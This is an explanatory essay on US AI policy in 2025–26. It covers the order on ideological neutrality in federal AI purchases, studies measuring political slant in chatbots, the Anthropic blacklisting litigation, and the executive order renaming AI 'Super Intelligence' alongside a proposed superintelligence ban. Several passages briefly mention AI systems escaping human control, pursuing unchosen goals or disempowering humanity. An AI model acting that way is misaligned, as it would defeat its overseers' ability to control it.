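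Suppose a user asks an AI model whether transgender girls should play on girls' sports teams. Trump raised this issue right after the passage on woke AI, and estimated that 97% of people agreed with him that they should not. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of respondents supported such restrictions. A neutral answer would give the arguments about fairness, safety and inclusion, report what is known about athletic performance, and let the user decide. The wording is also difficult, because "transgender girls" and "boys" each suggest an answer.

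The order defines DEI in AI to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. If explaining the case for inclusion counts as incorporating a concept, a model cannot both stay neutral and comply. The more sensible reading is that a model may explain these ideas but not assume they are true. The order does not specify this, and it lists no conservative ideas that a model should avoid assuming.

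A request for a one-sided essay, such as one in favor of reparations for slavery, is an easier case. The neutrality principle allows the essay because the user asked for the judgment. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for "factual information or analysis" and may not apply to open advocacy, though an agency would have good reason to object to invented statistics. A single essay reveals little about bias, so a better test is whether the model would argue the other side as readily and as well. The order's example about images of white people also involved unequal treatment of similar requests.

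### Measuring political slant

That comparison is the idea behind "prompt pairs", a method that both OMB and the Energy Department mention. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a test of this kind, in which neutrality means treating both sides alike. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The gaps among the top four are small, and Anthropic was grading its own products with its own model.

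*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) used human judges instead, so neutral in this study means that readers do not notice a lean. It collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 questions. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents saw less slant.

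These results support Trump's complaint that models lean left, at least as Americans saw the models of early 2025. They are compatible with Anthropic's better scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when nobody asks it to take a side. All of these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models agencies are buying in late 2026.

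Neither test would settle whether a model complies with the order, because neither measures accuracy or can show intent. A test based on perception can also penalize a true answer that sounds partisan. A model may pick up a slant from its training text, or from the people who rated its answers during training, without anyone having decided to put it there. The order's explicit ban covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it may miss much of the slant that Westwood and colleagues found.

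### The free-speech dispute

Critics object that the government is using its purchases to influence what AI models tell everyone. A developer usually trains one main model and sells it widely, so changing its training to satisfy a federal agency also changes the answers that students and journalists get. Vague rules make this worse, because a vendor that can't predict what officials will dislike has a reason to avoid whole subjects.

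GSA's final clause reduced this concern but didn't remove it. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the EFF worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for refusing to work with vendors over content that officials don't like. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought an official could still use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor", though less easily than under the earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar, took the changes as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

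Supporters can reply that any buyer may set specifications. A chatbot on an agency's website speaks for the agency, and no company has a right to sell the government one that campaigns for a party. The order also says that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. A vendor can often use the system prompt to adjust a model for federal users without changing it for anyone else. The effect of the neutral instruction in Westwood and colleagues' study suggests that such an adjustment would at least partly work.

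Two Supreme Court cases show roughly what conditions the government can attach to federal funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government bar family planning clinics from counseling patients about abortion within a program it funded. In 2013, it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that controlled their speech outside the program. The order is easier to defend where it concerns how a model behaves for federal users than where it requires that models be "developed" according to the principles, since the same development process usually shapes the version everyone else uses. Trump went beyond purchasing when he urged "all American companies" to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", but that was only encouragement, which the Constitution allows.

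The Anthropic case shows how the government can pressure a vendor beyond declining to buy from it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. She wrote that the Pentagon could "just stop using Claude", and that punishing Anthropic instead was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise noted that the government could have simply ended the contract.

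The courts have disagreed. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The California court later called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in its summary-judgment order.

A developer that sells chatbots to agencies for a dollar would lose little if those sales ended, but much more if it lost every customer that also works for the Pentagon. A company that has watched this happen to Anthropic may be careful about what its models say even if no agency ever enforces the order.

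## The name: from "artificial" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump said in the July 2025 speech that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence". "We should change the name. I actually mean that," he said, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He said AI was not artificial: "It's genius. It's pure genius." PC Gamer's hardware writer noted in *'We should change the name' Trump says of artificial intelligence* that Trump had proposed no replacement, and guessed that he might prefer "superintelligence".

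Trump does not seem to have acted on the idea for more than a year. The Plan and the three July orders all used "AI". In September 2026, he posted several polls on Truth Social asking what to call the technology. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of them, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". He said that all American documents "and hopefully the world's" would use "super" instead from then on. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in a later poll, "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

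### The order of 29 September

A week after the UN speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, the executive branch will no longer recognize the old terms.

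The rule has wide exceptions, which the law firm Wiley set out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

In the order, Trump justified the new name by the technology's capabilities, arguing that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use and that the most advanced systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In person, he mostly objected to the sound of the word "artificial", which he called a "fake word" at the signing (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*).

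The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, so the new name did not change which systems federal law covers. But the order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, Kratsios must also address possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes. Only Congress could enact the legislation. Kratsios does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, though he may have submitted one privately.

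### What the words mean

"Artificial" can mean man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The man-made sense fits that project best, since its aim was to build machines that could reason and learn. Trump takes the word to mean fake. The White House made a related complaint in its fact sheet, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This has some basis, because the Dartmouth proposal discussed making machines "simulate" intelligence.

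"Superintelligence", usually written as one word, was already a technical term for an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it with a 2014 book of that name, which was mostly about how such a system could escape human control.

The order uses "Super Intelligence" in a much broader sense. It borrows the statutory definition in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which sets no minimum level of ability. The definition covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for human-defined objectives. Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

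| | Spam filter | Current chatbot | System that outperforms every human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, as in man-made | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial, as in fake | No | Disputed | No |
| Superintelligence, as researchers use it | No | No | Yes |
| "Super Intelligence" under the order | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A modern spam filter meets the definition easily. People give it the objective of separating junk from wanted mail, it learns a model from examples, and it predicts which kind each new message is. Moving a message to the junk folder influences a virtual environment. Since 29 September, then, a federal agency that describes its spam filter on its website should call it Super Intelligence. (A filter that only checks messages against a handwritten list of banned words may not count, because it doesn't build a model.)

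A chatbot meets the definition too. Whether its intelligence is "fake" depends on whether producing intelligent answers is enough to be intelligent, which philosophers dispute. The best chatbots now outperform most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they are not superintelligent in the research sense, which requires surpassing the best people at nearly everything.

The third system is the only one that researchers would call superintelligence, and the only one whose status under the order is in doubt. The statute's definition refers to "human-defined objectives", but much of the worry about superintelligence concerns systems that pursue goals nobody chose for them. On a strict reading, such a system could fall outside the definition. A court would more likely find that its developers had given it some objective in training, and that this was enough to meet the definition.

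### What happens to a ban on superintelligence

The new name arrived during a campaign against what the term previously meant. On 23 September, the day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban.

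The order does not change what the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit, because the bill has its own definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

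The problem is more likely to arise in the public argument about the bill. Someone who learned from federal websites that Super Intelligence is the official name for ordinary AI could reasonably think that Sanders wants to ban ChatGPT, and opponents of the bill have no reason to correct them. Government notices would also become hard to follow, because one agency could approve "SI" for its clerks while another prosecuted people for developing superintelligence.

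The legal risk would be greater if Congress adopted a definition of SI as broad as the order's. A later law that banned "super intelligence" without redefining it could then cover spam filters. Competent drafters would avoid this by writing their own definition, as Sanders and Casar did, or by banning specific capabilities instead of using the term.

The federal term "Super Intelligence" differs from the research term "superintelligence" only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same when spoken. Professional writers already mix them up. The summary above Dickey's article, which is for specialists in privacy and AI governance, spells the new federal term "superintelligence", and Lawler spelled it the same way.

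Some of this confusion predates Trump's order, which added another meaning of "superintelligence" to at least two already in use in Washington. The bill sets a lower bar than researchers do, since it requires a system only to match human performance, and only across "a broad range" of tasks. It is unclear from the summary whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, some current chatbots arguably qualify already.

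### Is the new name better?

The argument from accuracy is strongest for the most advanced models, which can do things that "automation" or "imitation" describes badly. But the new name applies to everything the statute covers, including spam filters, while Trump's reasons in the order are about "frontier systems" and would justify a special name only for the best models. The historical claim is also doubtful, because McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Today's systems are arguably catching up with what they envisioned.

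Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the term more modestly, telling Giella that it acknowledges the direction in which the industry is already moving. That makes the name a forecast, which may well come true, but a label for existing products should describe what they do now. Some experts have similarly called the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

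The other argument for the change concerns public image. Lawler wrote that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear a public backlash against AI and data centers, and hope the new term will suggest the technology's promise without its bad reputation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has started calling data centers "superintelligence factories".

It isn't clear that this will work. In a YouGov poll taken the week Trump signed the order, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". People who worry about AI rarely do so because they think it is fake. The new name is also the term people use for the most frightening version of the technology. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Someone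 who reads that after seeing the new name on a federal website may become more worried about AI.

Critics also think the new name distracts from regulation. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, cited Liam Lafferty, the founder of a software company, who argued that the change risks turning a governance problem into a branding exercise and drawing attention away from accountability, privacy and security. The timing gives this some support, since Politico reported that the order came "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump announced the name in a speech at the UN in which he also rejected those calls, saying of super intelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

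That is weaker evidence of a deliberate distraction than it looks, because Trump was already complaining about "artificial" in July 2025, long before the September campaign for a ban. He seems to dislike the word itself. Walker found it unclear whether he meant to invoke the research term, and the White House did not immediately answer her question about it. Trump also still addressed safety. On the day he signed the order, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside assessments of their most advanced models, though nobody can enforce it in court.

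### Who uses it

Some company representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government, and others did not expect the term to spread further. At the White House event, Huang said "AI", then corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this."

The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own, under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The orders don't conflict legally, because Trump's binds federal agencies and Newsom's binds California's. But a company that reports to both governments now needs to use both terms. Dickey warned that the two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational context.

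Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not use "SI" either. He made an exception for a frontier large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", a use much closer to the research meaning than to Trump's. Congress never had to follow the order, but Lieu's objection matters because Congress would have to vote for Kratsios's definition.

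Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. According to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department told its staff in October to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged. Yet Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Some of those names are acronyms, such as MAESTRO, that would be awkward to change.

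The White House has had the same trouble. Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reports that on 8 October Trump posted that anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", while his own staff were still using the term. Even the web page that carries the order has a menu headed "Lead the World in AI".

On 4 December Trump defended the name again. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, adding that at times it could be "too super" and that some care was needed. This caution was consistent with his existing policy, since he had also said "we have to be careful" at the UN while promising not to rein AI in. But the remark doesn't fit the definition in his own order, which covers a spam filter as fully as any more capable system. AI can be "too super" only if "super" refers to how capable a system is, as it does when researchers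 use the word.
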